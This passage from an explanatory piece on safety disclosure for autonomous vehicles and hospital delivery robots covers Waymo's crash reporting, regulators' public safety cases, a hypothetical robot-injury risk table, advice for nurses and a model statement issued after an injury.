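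O'Malley is right that the photograph proved nothing about the software, but overstates the case by writing that nobody is getting hurt. By Waymo's published rates, its driverless cars had been in about 180 crashes involving a reported injury by the end of that month, regardless of fault. The disbelief was also understandable, because the company had used a baffling job title and outsiders had no way to check who was in control. As O'Malley understood it, the car had been driving itself until shortly before the driver pulled out, so the exact time of the handover mattered. Waymo could have published that time and given the log to the police and TfL.

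Critics who call company safety reports marketing are partly right. Companies choose when to publish, and their press releases usually lead with the most flattering percentage. But Waymo also publishes the data behind its comparisons, so outsiders can recalculate them and find the weak points. A report without data deserves more suspicion. Cruise published a safety report in 2022 but still wasn't candid a year later. Readers can learn more from whether a company publishes bad results on a schedule it set in advance, using definitions it can't change afterwards.

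Companies object, with some reason, that full disclosure would help competitors and attackers. A rival could copy training methods, and a vandal could use a precise description of what blinds a sensor. But a company can explain an accident clearly while keeping details of its software secret. The public version of Exponent's analysis leaves out many technical details for commercial reasons, yet readers can still follow why the car moved.

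British nuclear regulators have a workable compromise for new reactor designs. The designer publishes its safety documents online, without commercial and security secrets, and answers public comments, while the regulator sees everything. The robot's maker could do the same with a ten-page summary of the safety case. The summary should give the injury target, the conditions in which the robots may run, the detection results for each group of people, the remaining doubts and the assessor's name. It should also disclose the failure to detect arms under thick blankets, despite the bad publicity this will bring, because nurses can act on that information immediately.

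### One risk in three forms

The hospital's original target was one serious injury per million robot-hours. All the figures and details in this example are assumed.

| Audience | Wording | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | At most one serious injury per million robot-hours; this is a target that injury records can't yet confirm | Few people can picture a million robot-hours |
| Managers and the public | About one serious injury every five years across all fifty robots | It sounds like four safe years followed by a bad one |
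| Nurses | Of 1,000 nurses who each spent 500 hours a year near the robots, about two might suffer a serious injury in a year | It may suggest that nurses are at greatest risk, when frail patients are |

At the target rate, there is about an 18 per cent chance of an injury in the first year and a 37 per cent chance of no injuries in five years. The public version should include these figures, or people will think the hospital lied if somebody gets hurt in the first month. The nurses' figure is adjusted for robots spending only a quarter of their hours near people, and it is probably too high because it doesn't account for everyone else who might share the risk.

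A nurse can't do much with any of these numbers. The hospital should put the advice first:

> A robot may not detect a drip line, a person on the floor or an arm under a blanket. If a patient falls, press the red button on any robot nearby. If a robot touches someone, keep its wheels locked until you know exactly where that person is. If a robot blocks a fire exit and isn't touching anyone, pull the handle and push the robot aside.

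In total, the robots cause 60 per cent fewer serious injuries than porters did, but the original target would double the risk to patients, visitors and other staff. A poster on a ward should therefore give the figure for patients rather than the total, which managers will be tempted to include. They can give porters a separate figure.

### The first statement after an injury

Suppose a robot hits a patient who has fallen on Ward 6, stops, and then moves again before a nurse presses the button. Within an hour, the hospital could send this to staff, families and reporters, having already phoned the patient's family and the workplace safety authority:

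> At about 2.10 this afternoon, a delivery robot hit a patient who was lying on the floor of a ward. It stopped, then moved forward about half a metre while the patient was still against it. Doctors are treating the patient for a leg injury. We don't yet know why the robot failed to detect the patient or why it moved again. We have stopped all fifty robots, and porters are making the deliveries. If a stopped robot is in your way, please ask staff to move it. We are keeping all recordings for investigators. We will publish an update at 6 p.m., even if we have nothing new to report.

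A nervous manager will want to delete the second sentence. The statement leaves out the ward and any pictures to protect the patient's privacy, but privacy is a good reason to withhold a video, not the fact that the robot moved. The statement also doesn't mention that the patient had been told to stay in bed, or how many safe hours the fleet has run.

If the hospital learns about the robot's second movement after sending its first account, it should send a correction to everyone who received that account, with the new fact in the opening line. One person should keep the list of recipients, attend every briefing and ask each official to repeat back what the robot did. If an official says the robot hit someone and stopped, the briefing should continue until the official understands that it moved again.
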